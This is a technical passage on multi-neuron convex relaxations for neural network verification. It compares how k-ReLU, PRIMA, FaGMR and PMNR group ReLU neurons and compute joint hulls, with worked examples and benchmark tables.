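Overlapping pairs do not lower the bound of 3 on the full sum, because the point with xᵢ = 0.5 and yᵢ = 0.75 for every neuron satisfies all six pair constraints and its outputs sum to 3. Overlapping pairs can help with other objectives. For y₁ + y₃, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} give a bound of 3, the same as the triangle relaxation, and adding {1, 3} lowers it to the exact value of 2. With groups of three, overlap lowers the bound on the full sum from 3 to 7/3, and closing the remaining gap requires a constraint on all four outputs.

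## Choosing which neurons to group

Any choice of groups gives a sound relaxation, and adding a group can only tighten it. For a given k, using every possible group of k unstable neurons is therefore the most precise choice, but it usually takes too much computation. Practical selection rules are designed to keep most of the precision with far fewer groups.

### Disjoint groups with large triangles

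For k = 2 and k = 3, k-ReLU splits the unstable neurons of a layer into disjoint groups. Singh and colleagues group together neurons whose triangle relaxations have large areas, where the area for input bounds l and u is −lu/2. This amounts to sorting the neurons by area and cutting the sorted list into groups of k.

A large triangle contains many input-output pairs that the ReLU cannot produce, so a joint constraint could remove more of them. However, the triangle's area depends only on the neuron's own input interval, and a joint hull is tighter than separate triangles only if the neurons' inputs depend on each other.

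The rule can pair the wrong neurons. Suppose a layer has the inputs x₁ = 2a, x₂ = 2b, x₃ = 1.5a and x₄ = 1.5b, where a and b vary independently over [−1, 1]. The triangle areas are 2, 2, 1.125 and 1.125, so the rule pairs neuron 1 with 2 and neuron 3 with 4. The inputs of each pair fill their box, so the joint hulls are no tighter than the separate triangles. The best upper bound on y₁ − y₃ is 1, because at a = 0 the relaxation allows y₁ = 1 and y₃ = 0. Pairing neuron 1 with neuron 3 would let the verifier use the relation −0.5 ≤ x₁ − x₃ ≤ 0.5, which lowers the bound to the true maximum of 0.5.

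For k above 3, k-ReLU saves computation by intersecting the hulls of all three-neuron subsets of a group instead of computing the group's full hull. A group of five has 10 such subsets, so 100 neurons need 200 hulls in groups of five and 1,200 in groups of ten. kPoly, the verifier that combines k-ReLU with DeepPoly, used groups of five on two large convolutional networks. On three other networks, it chose k to keep the total number of three-neuron hulls at or below 500. On all five networks, it also saved time by using plain triangles in either the first ReLU layer or the first three.

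### Overlapping groups

Disjoint groups leave most pairs of neurons without a joint constraint. There are 4,950 pairs among 100 neurons, and 33 disjoint triples contain only 99 of them. PRIMA therefore lets groups overlap. Müller and colleagues argue that many small, overlapping groups can capture most of the dependencies in a layer. Their rule has three parameters, n_s, k and s:

1. Sort the unstable neurons by the volume of their single-neuron relaxation. For a ReLU, this is the area of the triangle.
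2. Cut the sorted list into sets of n_s neurons.
3. Within each set, choose groups of k neurons so that no two groups share more than s neurons.

The usual setting for ReLU networks is n_s = 100, k = 3 and s = 1. With s = 1, two triples may share one neuron but not two. Each neuron has 99 possible partners, and each triple containing it uses two of them, so a neuron can belong to at most 49 triples. Counting 49 triples for each of the 100 neurons counts every triple three times, so there are at most 100 × 49 / 3 triples, or 1,633 after rounding down. That is about 1% of the 161,700 possible triples, but 1,633 triples with no pair in common would include 4,899 different pairs, which is 99% of all pairs.

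The same counting gives the limits for other settings. The table assumes 100 unstable neurons and groups of three.

| Setting | Most groups allowed | Pairs that share a group |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint triples | 33 | 2% |
| n_s = 5, all triples in each set (k-ReLU with groups of five) | 200 | 4% |
| n_s = 10, s = 1 | 130 | 8% |
| n_s = 20, s = 1 | 300 | 18% |
| n_s = 100, s = 1 | 1,633 | 99% |
| n_s = 100, s = 2 (all triples) | 161,700 | 100% |

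Small sets save time, but two neurons in different sets cannot share a group. For ReLU networks, Müller and colleagues usually make n_s large enough for the whole layer to fit in one set. The sorting step then no longer restricts which neurons can share a group, and the limit on overlap mainly determines the groups by spreading them evenly.

PRIMA can also handle groups of four, but Müller and colleagues found that many different small groups made better use of the time. On one MNIST network, raising n_s from 20 to 100, k from 3 to 4, or s from 1 to 2 slowed the verifier without increasing the number of proofs, at least when they used no other refinement.

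### Comparing the rules with random groups

Comparing the area rule with random groups separates the benefit of the selection rule from the benefit of grouping itself. Singh and colleagues ran this comparison on 100 images with ConvSmall, a small convolutional network for MNIST. Triangles alone proved 20 images robust. k-ReLU proved 35 with the area rule and 34 with random groups, although the random groups gave looser bounds. So 14 of the 15 additional proofs did not depend on the area rule. The test covers only one network, and a difference of one image is too small to show that either way of choosing groups proves more.

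Müller and colleagues measured the bounds themselves, which makes smaller differences visible. They used the first 100 test images of CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, and another network called ConvSmall. Let h be the lower bound that a grouping gives on f_t − f_j, the margin between the correct class and another class. They computed

gain = (h − h_triangle) / (h_PRIMA − h_triangle),

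so triangles score 0% and PRIMA's standard grouping, with n_s = 100, k = 3 and s = 1, scores 100%. They then removed groups at random from the standard grouping, and also drew entirely random triples.

| Number of groups, relative to the standard grouping | Gain with PRIMA's groups | Gain with random groups |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 37% | about 34% |
| The same number | 100% | about 90% |
| Twice as many | not tested | about 100% |

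Repeating the experiment with different random seeds gave consistent results. Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to some random groups overlapping heavily and some neurons possibly being left out of every group. They conclude that PRIMA is "relatively insensitive to the exact groupings", as long as it uses enough groups.

Counting pairs supports this explanation. In a single set of 100 neurons, 1,633 triples chosen under the limit s = 1 link 99% of the pairs. The same number of random triples links only about 63%, because many pairs repeat, and twice as many random triples link about 86%. With a tenth as many triples, repeated pairs are rare, and the shares are almost the same, 9.9% with the limit and 9.4% at random.

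However, the gain grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. A tenth of the groups gives more than a third of the gain, and doubling the number of random groups adds only about 10 percentage points. Earlier groups already imply much of what a later group could contribute.

### Estimating a hull before computing it

If many groups add nothing new, a verifier could save time by dropping them before it computes their hulls. Tang, Zheng and Liu, in *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, call a group redundant if the constraints of other groups already imply its own. In their example, three neurons form three possible pairs, one of which is redundant. The example is extreme because the inputs of every pair fill their box, so no pair improves on the triangle relaxation.

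Their 2023 verifier, FaGMR (Fast Grouping for Multi-neuron Relaxation), replaces PRIMA's selection rule and keeps the rest of PRIMA. It estimates the volume of each candidate's hull from its input region P, which is cheap to compute because it has only k dimensions instead of 2k. The output of neuron i lies between 0 and uᵢ, so the hull fits inside P × [0, u₁] × … × [0, u_k]. This gives the upper estimate

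Vol(P) · u₁ · … · u_k.

The lower estimate uses only the intervals:

(u₁ − l₁)u₁ · … · (u_k − l_k)u_k / (2k)!

The upper estimate is a true bound, but the lower one can be too high. If two neurons always receive the same input, their hull has volume 0, while the formula gives a positive number. This error may lead to a poor choice of groups, but it cannot cause a false proof.

FaGMR takes each unstable neuron in turn and goes through all the groups that contain it, keeping a list of selected groups:

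- If a candidate's upper estimate is no larger than the largest lower estimate on the list, the candidate replaces the whole list.
- If its lower estimate is at least as large as the smallest upper estimate on the list, FaGMR drops it.
- Otherwise, the candidate joins the list.

The final selection combines the lists of all neurons. Tang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with five neurons and k = 2. Neuron 1 has the interval [−1, 1], and its possible partners have the intervals shown below.

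| Partner | Partner's interval | Area of P | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [−2, 2] | 4 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 3 | [−1, 1] | 1.75 | 1/6 | 1.75 |
| 4 | [−3, 3] | 8 | 3/2 | 24 |
| 5 | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 1/24 | 1/2 |

(The paper prints 4, 1 and 9 for the first three upper estimates, but its own formula gives the values in the table.) FaGMR adds the groups with partners 2, 3 and 4 to the list in turn. It then replaces all three with the group with partner 5, whose upper estimate of 1/2 is below the lower estimate of 3/2 for partner 4. This comparison involves only one group on the list, so the rule can discard others that might be just as tight. The result also depends on the order. If FaGMR processed partner 5 first, the group with partner 3 would stay on the list as well.

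FaGMR's rule tends to make the opposite choice from k-ReLU's. k-ReLU groups the neurons with the largest triangles, whereas FaGMR favors groups with a small hull volume, which often just means that the neurons have narrow intervals. In the example, neuron 5 has the narrowest interval, and all four of its pairs are among the six groups that FaGMR selects. The dependence between inputs affects the estimates only through the volume of P. Comparing the hull's volume with that of the separate triangles would measure more directly what a group adds.

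The rule still works well in practice. Tang and colleagues compared FaGMR with PRIMA at n_s = 70 and s = 1, the default in PRIMA's code, using triples throughout. The table gives the average number of groups and average time per problem for five of their nine ReLU tests.

| Network | Groups, PRIMA | Groups, FaGMR | Seconds, PRIMA | Seconds, FaGMR | Proved, PRIMA | Proved, FaGMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
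| MNIST 9×100 | 338 | 139 | 61.6 | 57.6 | 911 of 947 | 911 |
| MNIST 6×200 | 1,500 | 877 | 68.6 | 57.6 | 958 of 972 | 959 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 259 | 126 | 89.6 | 96.9 | 924 of 929 | 926 |
| CIFAR10 ConvSmall | 2,300 | 1,400 | 34.6 | 24.2 | 452 of 471 | 452 |
| CIFAR10 ResNet2b | 7,000 | 1,100 | 407.5 | 199.4 | 158 of 161 | 158 |

FaGMR was 11.2% faster on average, ranging from 8% slower on ConvBig to 51% faster on ResNet2b. It never proved fewer problems than PRIMA. On ConvBig it proved two more, both of which made PRIMA run out of memory.

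The speed-up is smaller than the drop in the number of groups because solving linear programs often takes most of the time. On a 5×100 MNIST network, choosing groups for all the test problems took FaGMR 350 seconds in total, compared with less than a second for PRIMA. FaGMR's groups reduced the time for generating constraints from 6,400 to 2,800 seconds, but the time for solving linear programs fell only from 39,000 to 35,800. Choosing groups could also become slow on larger layers, since FaGMR checks every possible triple.

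Tang and colleagues also report 46.7% more proofs on average than α,β-CROWN, but they ran α,β-CROWN on CPUs, and it was designed for GPUs.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

Triangle areas and hull volumes measure how loose a relaxation is at the neurons, but a loose relaxation does little harm if the neuron barely affects the output that the verifier needs to bound. Branch-and-bound verifiers already have to estimate this effect, because they look for the neuron whose split would improve the output bound most.

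Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, adapt one of these branching heuristics to the choice of groups. Their method, PMNR, selects only two or three neurons from a single layer and relaxes all the others separately:

1. For each unstable neuron, assume that it is on one of its branches and compute linear lower and upper bounds on the network's output. Do the same for its other branches.
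2. Combine the bounds from all branches. The average width of the resulting output range is the neuron's score.
3. Find the layer with the largest total score, and select the two or three neurons with the highest scores in it.

PMNR fixes the form of each joint inequality in advance instead of computing a convex hull for these neurons. It gives every selected neuron a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1 and searches for the tightest constant it can prove. To prove a constant, it bounds the expression separately for each combination of branches and keeps the weakest bound, which is valid for every combination. At least two coefficients must be non-zero, so d neurons have 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations of coefficients, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Shmuel and Katz use at most three neurons to limit the computation.

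A small example in the paper involves proving that an output is never negative. DeepPoly cannot prove this because its range for the output, [−0.15, 40.1], includes negative values. Eight joint inequalities on the two ReLUs of the last hidden layer narrow the range to [0.1, 26.1], which proves the property. Adding four more inequalities on an earlier layer gives the same range.

Shmuel and Katz built PMNR into Marabou, a complete verifier, and used it only to compute the initial bounds, before Marabou starts splitting cases. They compared it with DeepPoly in the same role and with PMNR-ALL, their own variant, which generates the same kind of inequality for every run of two or three consecutive unstable neurons in every layer. They tested on 344 robustness queries for fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. A query counts as solved if Marabou finds a proof or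 a counterexample.

| Activation functions in the network | Queries | PMNR | DeepPoly | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5×100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8×100 | 100 | 98 | 33 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14×28 | 36 | 29 | 26 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU, sigmoid and ReLU | 36 | 27 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 301 | 202 | 94 |

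A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. PMNR solved 99 more queries than DeepPoly, but 65 of these were on the 8×100 network. PMNR was slower on many easy queries because it did extra work when DeepPoly's bounds were already good enough.

PMNR-ALL runs a separate optimisation for every inequality and every combination of branches, so each group takes a lot of time. PRIMA obtains a group's constraints much faster, so the poor result for PMNR-ALL does not mean that PRIMA uses too many groups. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA and k-ReLU to future work. On the network with products and softmax, where PMNR-ALL had enough time to finish, it solved all 36 queries and PMNR solved 29, so more groups can still help when the verifier has time to process them.

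### How close these rules come to the best grouping

Tang and colleagues also ran PRIMA with all possible triples, which shows the most that any selection of triples could achieve in that verifier. In the four tests where this version never ran out of memory, it proved a total of one more problem than PRIMA's usual selection. But the usual selection had already proved at least 95% of the problems in each of these tests, so a better grouping could not have raised the count much. Harder problems might show clearer differences between the selection rules.

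Finding the best selection under a fixed budget is much harder than using every group. There are about 10⁹³ ways to divide 99 neurons into disjoint triples, so a verifier cannot try them all. k-ReLU, PRIMA, FaGMR and PMNR all use heuristics to choose groups, and none of their papers proves how close the chosen groups are to the best ones.

The best selection also depends on the property. In the earlier example with four ReLUs, grouping the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} gave no better bound on y₁ + y₃ than the triangle relaxation. Grouping {1, 3} and {2, 4} makes that bound exact but loses the exact bound on y₁ + y₂. No division into disjoint pairs is best for both sums. This matters because a verifier has to bound a different objective for each wrong class.

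## How k-ReLU bounds a group's inputs and computes its hull

Once k-ReLU has chosen a group, it needs a polytope P that contains every combination of inputs the group can receive. The tightest choice is the projection of S, the convex set computed up to this layer, onto the group's k inputs. But S has a variable for every neuron, and computing the projection means eliminating all of them except those k inputs. The standard method, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, removes a variable by combining each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. Eliminating a variable with 50 of each produces 2,500 new inequalities, and the number can grow again with the next variable.

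k-ReLU avoids this by using octahedral constraints, which fix the left-hand sides of the inequalities in advance. For each choice of coefficients −1, 0 or 1, it computes a number c such that

a₁x₁ + … + a_kx_k ≤ c

holds everywhere in S. These octahedral constraints define P. Müller and colleagues take the name from a program-analysis method that Clarisó and Cortadella published in 2007. A group of three has 26 constraints: 6 bound a single input, 12 link two inputs, and 8 link all three.

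Each left-hand side is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, like an ordinary neuron's input. As Roth points out, computing the extra bounds is therefore the same as bounding a layer with more neurons. A group of three adds ten neurons, each with a lower and an upper bound, so 33 disjoint triples add 330 neurons.

### Computing one bound with DeepPoly

kPoly obtains these bounds from DeepPoly's back-substitution, which can bound any linear expression over the neurons, as *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) gives the rule for a lower bound. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient by its linear upper bound, and each neuron that has a negative coefficient by its linear lower bound.

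In the toy network, substituting gives

x₁ + x₂ = (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a ≤ 2.

In the k-ReLU paper's numbering, this is x₃ + x₄ = 2x₁ ≤ 2. The interval bounds give only x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, since they miss that the b cancels. The other three sign choices complete the diamond. (The paper's text prints one of them as x₃ − x₄ ≤ −2. The right-hand side should be 2, since −2 would leave only one edge of the diamond.)

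In a deeper layer, back-substitution also has to pass through relaxed ReLUs. Suppose the toy network's next layer computes z₁ = y₁ + y₂ − 1 and z₂ = y₁ − y₂. DeepPoly finds that z₁ lies in [−1, 2] and z₂ in [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable. For their sum it finds

z₁ + z₂ = 2y₁ − 1 ≤ 2(0.5x₁ + 1) − 1 = x₁ + 1 ≤ 3,

while the intervals allow 4. With all eight octahedral constraints, the possible region for (z₁, z₂) shrinks considerably:

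| Region | Area |
|---|---|
| Box given by the intervals | 12 |
| Octahedral polytope P | 7 |
| Inputs that can actually occur | 4 |

P is exactly the projection of DeepPoly's constraints here, so putting more computation into the projection would not improve it. P is still larger than the true region because DeepPoly proves only y₁ + y₂ ≤ 3 in the first layer, and hence z₁ ≤ 2. The joint constraint from the diamond gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 and z₁ ≤ 1. Adding that bound reduces P to the true region.

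### Relations that the bounds leave out

Octahedral constraints describe a relation poorly when it requires coefficients other than −1, 0 and 1. Suppose x₁ = a and x₂ = 2a, with a in [−1, 1]. The inputs lie on a line segment, but the closest octahedral constraint is |x₁ − x₂| ≤ 1, which leaves a parallelogram with half the area of the box. The true value of y₂ − 2y₁ is always 0. Even when the linear program contains the equation x₂ = 2x₁, separate triangles give an upper bound of 1, and the joint hull over the parallelogram gives 0.5.

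The result would be exact if we added bounds on 2x₁ − x₂, or if we halved the weights that feed the second neuron and doubled those that use its output. This rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged, so the precision of octahedral constraints depends partly on how the neurons are scaled. Singh and colleagues report that the coefficients −1, 0 and 1 gave the highest precision in their experiments. According to Roth, it is an open problem whether a given number of relational constraints has a theoretically best arrangement.

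The constants can also be too loose. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy algorithm that solves the underlying linear programs only approximately. For example, let one number a in [−1, 1] feed two ReLUs, so that y₁ and y₂ are always equal, and let the next layer compute y₁ − 0.5 and y₂ − 0.5. Back-substitution bounds the difference of these two inputs by

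y₁ − y₂ ≤ (0.5a + 0.5) − 0 ≤ 1.

This is no better than the interval bounds. The other octahedral constraints don't cut anything from the box, so P is the full box and grouping the two neurons does not tighten the relaxation. A linear program with triangle relaxations would bound the difference by 0.5, and one with a joint relaxation of the first two ReLUs would give exactly 0.

A reviewer of the k-ReLU paper by Singh and colleagues asked why the method uses DeepPoly for these bounds when it already has an LP solver, and guessed that the reason was speed. This is plausible because the solver would need a separate linear program for each bound. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 200 interval bounds, and 33 disjoint triples add 660 relational ones.

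### The exact hull of one group

With P in hand, k-ReLU splits each ReLU into its two branches:

- C⁺ᵢ: xᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ = xᵢ
- C⁻ᵢ: xᵢ ≤ 0 and yᵢ = 0

Choosing one branch per neuron gives 2ᵏ sign patterns. Let Q_s be the intersection of the branches in pattern s. The group's joint relaxation is then

K = conv( all sets P ∩ Q_s ).

kPoly does both conversions this requires, from inequalities to corners and back, with a software library called cdd.

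The library implements the double description method, which maintains both the inequalities and the corners. To find the corners, it adds the inequalities one at a time. Each new inequality removes the corners that violate it and creates new ones where its boundary crosses an edge. The intermediate lists of corners can become much longer than the final one.

For the pair (z₁, z₂), the four pieces have 5, 5, 3 and 3 corners, of which 9 are distinct. Call the outputs v₁ = max(0, z₁) and v₂ = max(0, z₂). One inequality of the hull is

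2v₂ − z₂ ≤ z₁ + 1.

When v₂ = ReLU(z₂), the left side equals |z₂|, so this inequality follows from the input constraint |z₂| ≤ z₁ + 1. It bounds one neuron's output using the other neuron's input. At z₁ = −0.5 and z₂ = 0, it gives v₂ ≤ 0.25, while the triangle relaxation allows v₂ = 1.

The hull is exact for P, but P may contain inputs that the group never receives. Mao and colleagues study a stronger relaxation that always uses the exact input set and can also include stable neurons. If no layer has more than k neurons, their relaxation matches the best one that handles one layer at a time, but k-ReLU is not guaranteed to.

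### Combining the groups

If a layer has m groups with hulls K₁, …, K_m, the relaxation after the layer is

S_k-ReLU = S ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ K_m.

Because S is part of the intersection, the equations that connect each group's inputs to earlier layers remain in force.

On fully connected MNIST networks, kPoly also tightens the input bounds of later ReLUs by minimising and maximising each input over the resulting relaxation. The tighter bounds shrink DeepPoly's ReLU relaxations, which can tighten the octahedral constraints in deeper layers. On convolutional and residual networks, kPoly skips this refinement and uses the joint constraints only when it tries to prove the final property, so the input bounds are no tighter than DeepPoly's.

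### Replacing a group of five by ten triples

For groups of more than three neurons, kPoly intersects the hulls of all the group's triples instead of computing the full hull. With k = 5, the substitute is

K′ = K₁₂₃ ∩ K₁₂₄ ∩ … ∩ K₃₄₅.

This is at least as tight as 3-ReLU if every 3-ReLU group lies inside one of the larger groups and has an input polytope at least as large as the one used in K′. This is because K′ then includes constraints at least as strong as those of every 3-ReLU group.

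Singh and colleagues write that they ensure this condition, but it cannot hold between groups of five and a complete division into triples, because five is not a multiple of three. Suppose we sort 15 neurons by triangle area and cut the list into fives and, separately, into triples. The triples {4, 5, 6} and {10, 11, 12} each straddle two groups of five. 3-ReLU then constrains neurons 5 and 6 jointly, but the version with groups of five does not, so the latter can give a worse bound on some objectives. The guarantee does cover splitting each five into a triple and a pair, because the hull of a triple implies the constraints of every pair inside it.

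K′ can be much looser than the true five-neuron hull. For five inputs with |x₁| + … + |x₅| ≤ 2, the table shows the best upper bound on the sum of 2yᵢ − xᵢ over the five neurons.

| Relaxation | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Five triangles | 10 |
| One triple and one pair | 4 |
| All ten triples | 10/3 |
| The five-neuron hull | 2 |

Each triple's constraint limits its part of the sum to 2. Adding all ten constraints counts every neuron six times, so the whole sum is at most 20/6 = 10/3. The point with xᵢ = 0 and yᵢ = 1/3 for every neuron reaches this value, so no combination of the triples' constraints can give a tighter bound.

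The triples can also miss a relation completely. Let every input lie in [−1, 1], with |x₁| + … + |x₅| ≤ 4. Any three inputs can still take every combination of values in their box, so the triples are no better than triangles and bound the same sum by 5, while the five-neuron hull gives 4. More generally, five neurons have 242 octahedral constraints, and the triples use none of the 112 that involve four or five inputs. Singh and colleagues do not measure how much precision the substitute loses on real networks.

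### Choosing k under a budget

Dividing n neurons into groups of k and taking all triples in each group requires about

(n/k) · k(k − 1)(k − 2)/6 = n(k − 1)(k − 2)/6

hulls. The count grows linearly with the number of neurons but roughly with the square of k. The following table gives the largest k that fits the budget of 500 hulls kPoly uses on some networks, counting only complete groups.

| Unstable neurons to group | Largest k | Three-neuron hulls |
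|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 490 |
| 200 | 5 | 400 |
| 500 | 4 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 333 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 500 |

With more than about 1,500 neurons, even disjoint triples exceed the budget, so fewer neurons share a group as the number of possible dependencies grows.

### Where exact hulls become too slow

Exact hulls for groups of four neurons would recover some of the precision lost with groups of three, but Müller and colleagues report that each hull takes several minutes to compute.

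Müller and colleagues processed about 360 groups of three neurons for one image on a small MNIST network with layers of 100 neurons. Even at two minutes per group, 360 groups of four would take 12 hours if computed one after another. Computing exact hulls for groups of three is feasible, but it still took most of the running time on that network when they used it instead of their own approximation. k-ReLU therefore uses few groups, which overlap only where it takes several triples from the same small set of neurons.

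## How PRIMA builds a group's hull one output at a time

k-ReLU computes a group's hull in a single step, directly in 2k dimensions. PRIMA starts from the same kind of octahedral input polytope P, but it adds the outputs one at a time and takes a smaller hull after each addition. Müller and colleagues call this the Split-Bound-Lift Method (SBLM).

### The recursion

SBLM takes a polytope and an ordered list of outputs, and it calls itself on smaller and smaller parts of the polytope:

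1. If the list is empty, return the polytope unchanged.
2. Otherwise, remove the first output yᵢ from the list. Cut the polytope into a part with xᵢ ≥ 0 and a part with xᵢ ≤ 0.
3. Run SBLM on each part with the rest of the list.
4. Add yᵢ as a new coordinate to both results. Set yᵢ = xᵢ on the first and yᵢ = 0 on the second.
5. Return the convex hull of the two.

The recursion cuts P into its 2ᵏ pieces, one for each sign pattern, before it adds any output. The cuts form a binary tree with P at the root and the pieces at the leaves. On the way back up the tree, SBLM takes one hull for each pair of siblings, so a group of k neurons needs 2ᵏ − 1 hulls. The first output on the list determines the first cut, but SBLM adds it last.

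PRIMA computes the hulls in step 5 with an approximate algorithm called PDDM, but the recursion works with any sound hull algorithm.

### A worked example

Müller and colleagues demonstrate SBLM on the earlier diamond with its top cut off:

|x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1.2.

This region has corners at (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0.8, 1.2), (2, 0) and (0, −2). Taking the outputs in the order y₁, y₂, SBLM cuts the region at x₁ = 0 and then cuts each half at x₂ = 0, giving four pieces. It then adds y₂ to each piece and joins the pieces within each half.

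In the left half, where x₁ ≤ 0, the upper piece has the corners (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2) and (0, 1.2), and there y₂ = x₂. The lower piece has the corners (0, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), and there y₂ = 0. Written as (x₁, x₂, y₂), these are five different points:

(0, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0), (−0.8, 1.2, 1.2), (0, 1.2, 1.2), (0, −2, 0).

The first four lie in the plane y₂ = x₂, and the fifth does not. The hull of all five is therefore a pyramid with a four-sided base and its apex at (0, −2, 0). Each of its five faces gives one inequality.

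| Face of the pyramid | Inequality |
|---|---|
| The base | y₂ ≥ x₂ |
| Apex, (0, 0, 0) and (−2, 0, 0) | y₂ ≥ 0 |
| Apex, (−2, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 1.2, 1.2) | x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2 |
| Apex, (−0.8, 1.2, 1.2) and (0, 1.2, 1.2) | 0.375x₂ − y₂ ≥ −0.75 |
| Apex, (0, 1.2, 1.2) and (0, 0, 0) | x₁ ≤ 0 |

The right half is the mirror image, so its hull has the same inequalities with −x₁ in place of x₁. The third becomes −x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2, the last becomes x₁ ≥ 0, and the others stay the same. Both lists omit the original limit x₂ ≤ 1.2 because x₂ ≤ y₂ ≤ 0.375x₂ + 0.75 already implies it.

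The inequality x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2 combines two edges of the diamond. On the upper piece, where y₂ = x₂, it becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ −2, which is the upper left edge. On the lower piece, where y₂ = 0, it becomes x₁ + x₂ ≥ −2, which is the lower left edge.

The last hull combines the two halves in the same way. SBLM adds y₁ to both pyramids, with y₁ = x₁ on the right and y₁ = 0 on the left. We need an inequality that becomes

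- −x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2 when y₁ = x₁, and
- x₁ + x₂ − 2y₂ ≥ −2 when y₁ = 0.

The second condition fixes everything except the coefficient c of y₁, so the inequality has the form x₁ + x₂ + cy₁ − 2y₂ ≥ −2. Setting y₁ = x₁ turns the coefficient of x₁ into 1 + c, which has to equal −1. Hence c = −2, and the inequality is

x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ −2.

This inequality holds on both halves, so it holds for every weighted average of their points, and therefore on the whole hull. The first round of hulls reduces the diamond's four edges to two inequalities, and the second round reduces those to one.

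The cut at x₁ = 0 also leaves its mark. The condition x₁ ≥ 0 on the right half becomes y₁ ≥ 0, which is trivially true on the left, where y₁ = 0. The condition x₁ ≤ 0 on the left half becomes y₁ ≥ x₁, which is trivially true on the right. The three remaining inequalities do not involve x₁ and carry over unchanged. The final list has six inequalities:

- x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ −2
- 0.375x₂ − y₂ ≥ −0.75
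- y₁ ≥ 0
- y₂ ≥ 0
- y₁ ≥ x₁
- y₂ ≥ x₂

Matching inequalities from two lists is not always enough. The inequality with 0.375 combines x₂ ≤ 1.2 on the upper piece with x₂ ≥ −2 on the lower one. The lower left piece's list does not include x₂ ≥ −2, although it follows from x₁ + x₂ ≥ −2 and x₁ ≤ 0. The two inequalities also have to be multiplied by 0.625 and 0.375, respectively, before they agree at x₂ = 0. A hull algorithm has to find such combinations, and there can be very many candidates.

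### Checking the result

The four pieces have seven different corners. The table lists each corner with its outputs and the amount by which it satisfies each inequality. An amount of 0 means the point lies on the face defined by that inequality.

| (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) | 2 + x₁ + x₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ | 0.75 + 0.375x₂ − y₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₁ − x₁ | y₂ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
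| (2, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, −2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 1.2, 0, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 1.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 1.2, 0, 1.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so the relaxation is sound. It is exact if the region that the six inequalities describe has no other corners.

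Without the second inequality, the region is the five-cornered simplex found earlier for the full diamond. The second inequality removes only the corner (0, 2, 0, 2), where 0.375x₂ − y₂ = −1.25. New corners can appear only on the four edges from the removed corner to the other corners. The boundary of the second inequality crosses three of these edges at the last three points of the table and meets the fourth at its far end, (0, −2, 0, 0). The region therefore has the seven corners in the table and no others, so the six inequalities describe the exact hull.

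### Why taking hulls early loses nothing

SBLM loses no information by taking the hull of each half before adding y₁, because y₁ is a linear function of the inputs on each half. If a point is a weighted average of several corners, its value of y₁ is the same weighted average of the corners' values. Adding y₁ to the hull therefore gives the same set as adding y₁ to the corners and then taking the hull. With exact hulls at every step, SBLM returns the same polytope as k-ReLU's direct computation.

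This argument depends on making all the cuts first. In the earlier example, one number x in [−1, 1] feeds two ReLUs, so their outputs are always equal. If we added y₁ before cutting at x₂ = 0, the first hull would be a triangle that allows y₁ = 0.5 at x = 0. A later cut at x₂ = 0 would keep this point and give it y₂ = 0, so the final relaxation would allow y₁ − y₂ = 0.5, just as separate triangles do. SBLM separates positive from negative x before taking any hull, so its relaxation enforces y₁ = y₂.

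The truncated diamond does not have this problem. *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) uses the same region to illustrate another method, which adds y₁ without first splitting the region. The intermediate hull has five inequalities, and cutting it at x₂ = 0 gives exactly the hulls of the upper and lower halves.

### Fewer dimensions and fewer corners

SBLM computes 2ᵏ − 1 hulls, and only the last has 2k dimensions. If a verifier added all the outputs first and then joined the same pieces two at a time, it would need just as many hulls, but all of them would have 2k dimensions.

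| Group size k | SBLM's hulls | Direct joining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 in 3 dimensions, 1 in 4 | 3 in 4 dimensions |
| 3 | 4 in 4 dimensions, 2 in 5, 1 in 6 | 7 in 6 dimensions |
| 4 | 8 in 5 dimensions, 4 in 6, 2 in 7, 1 in 8 | 15 in 8 dimensions |

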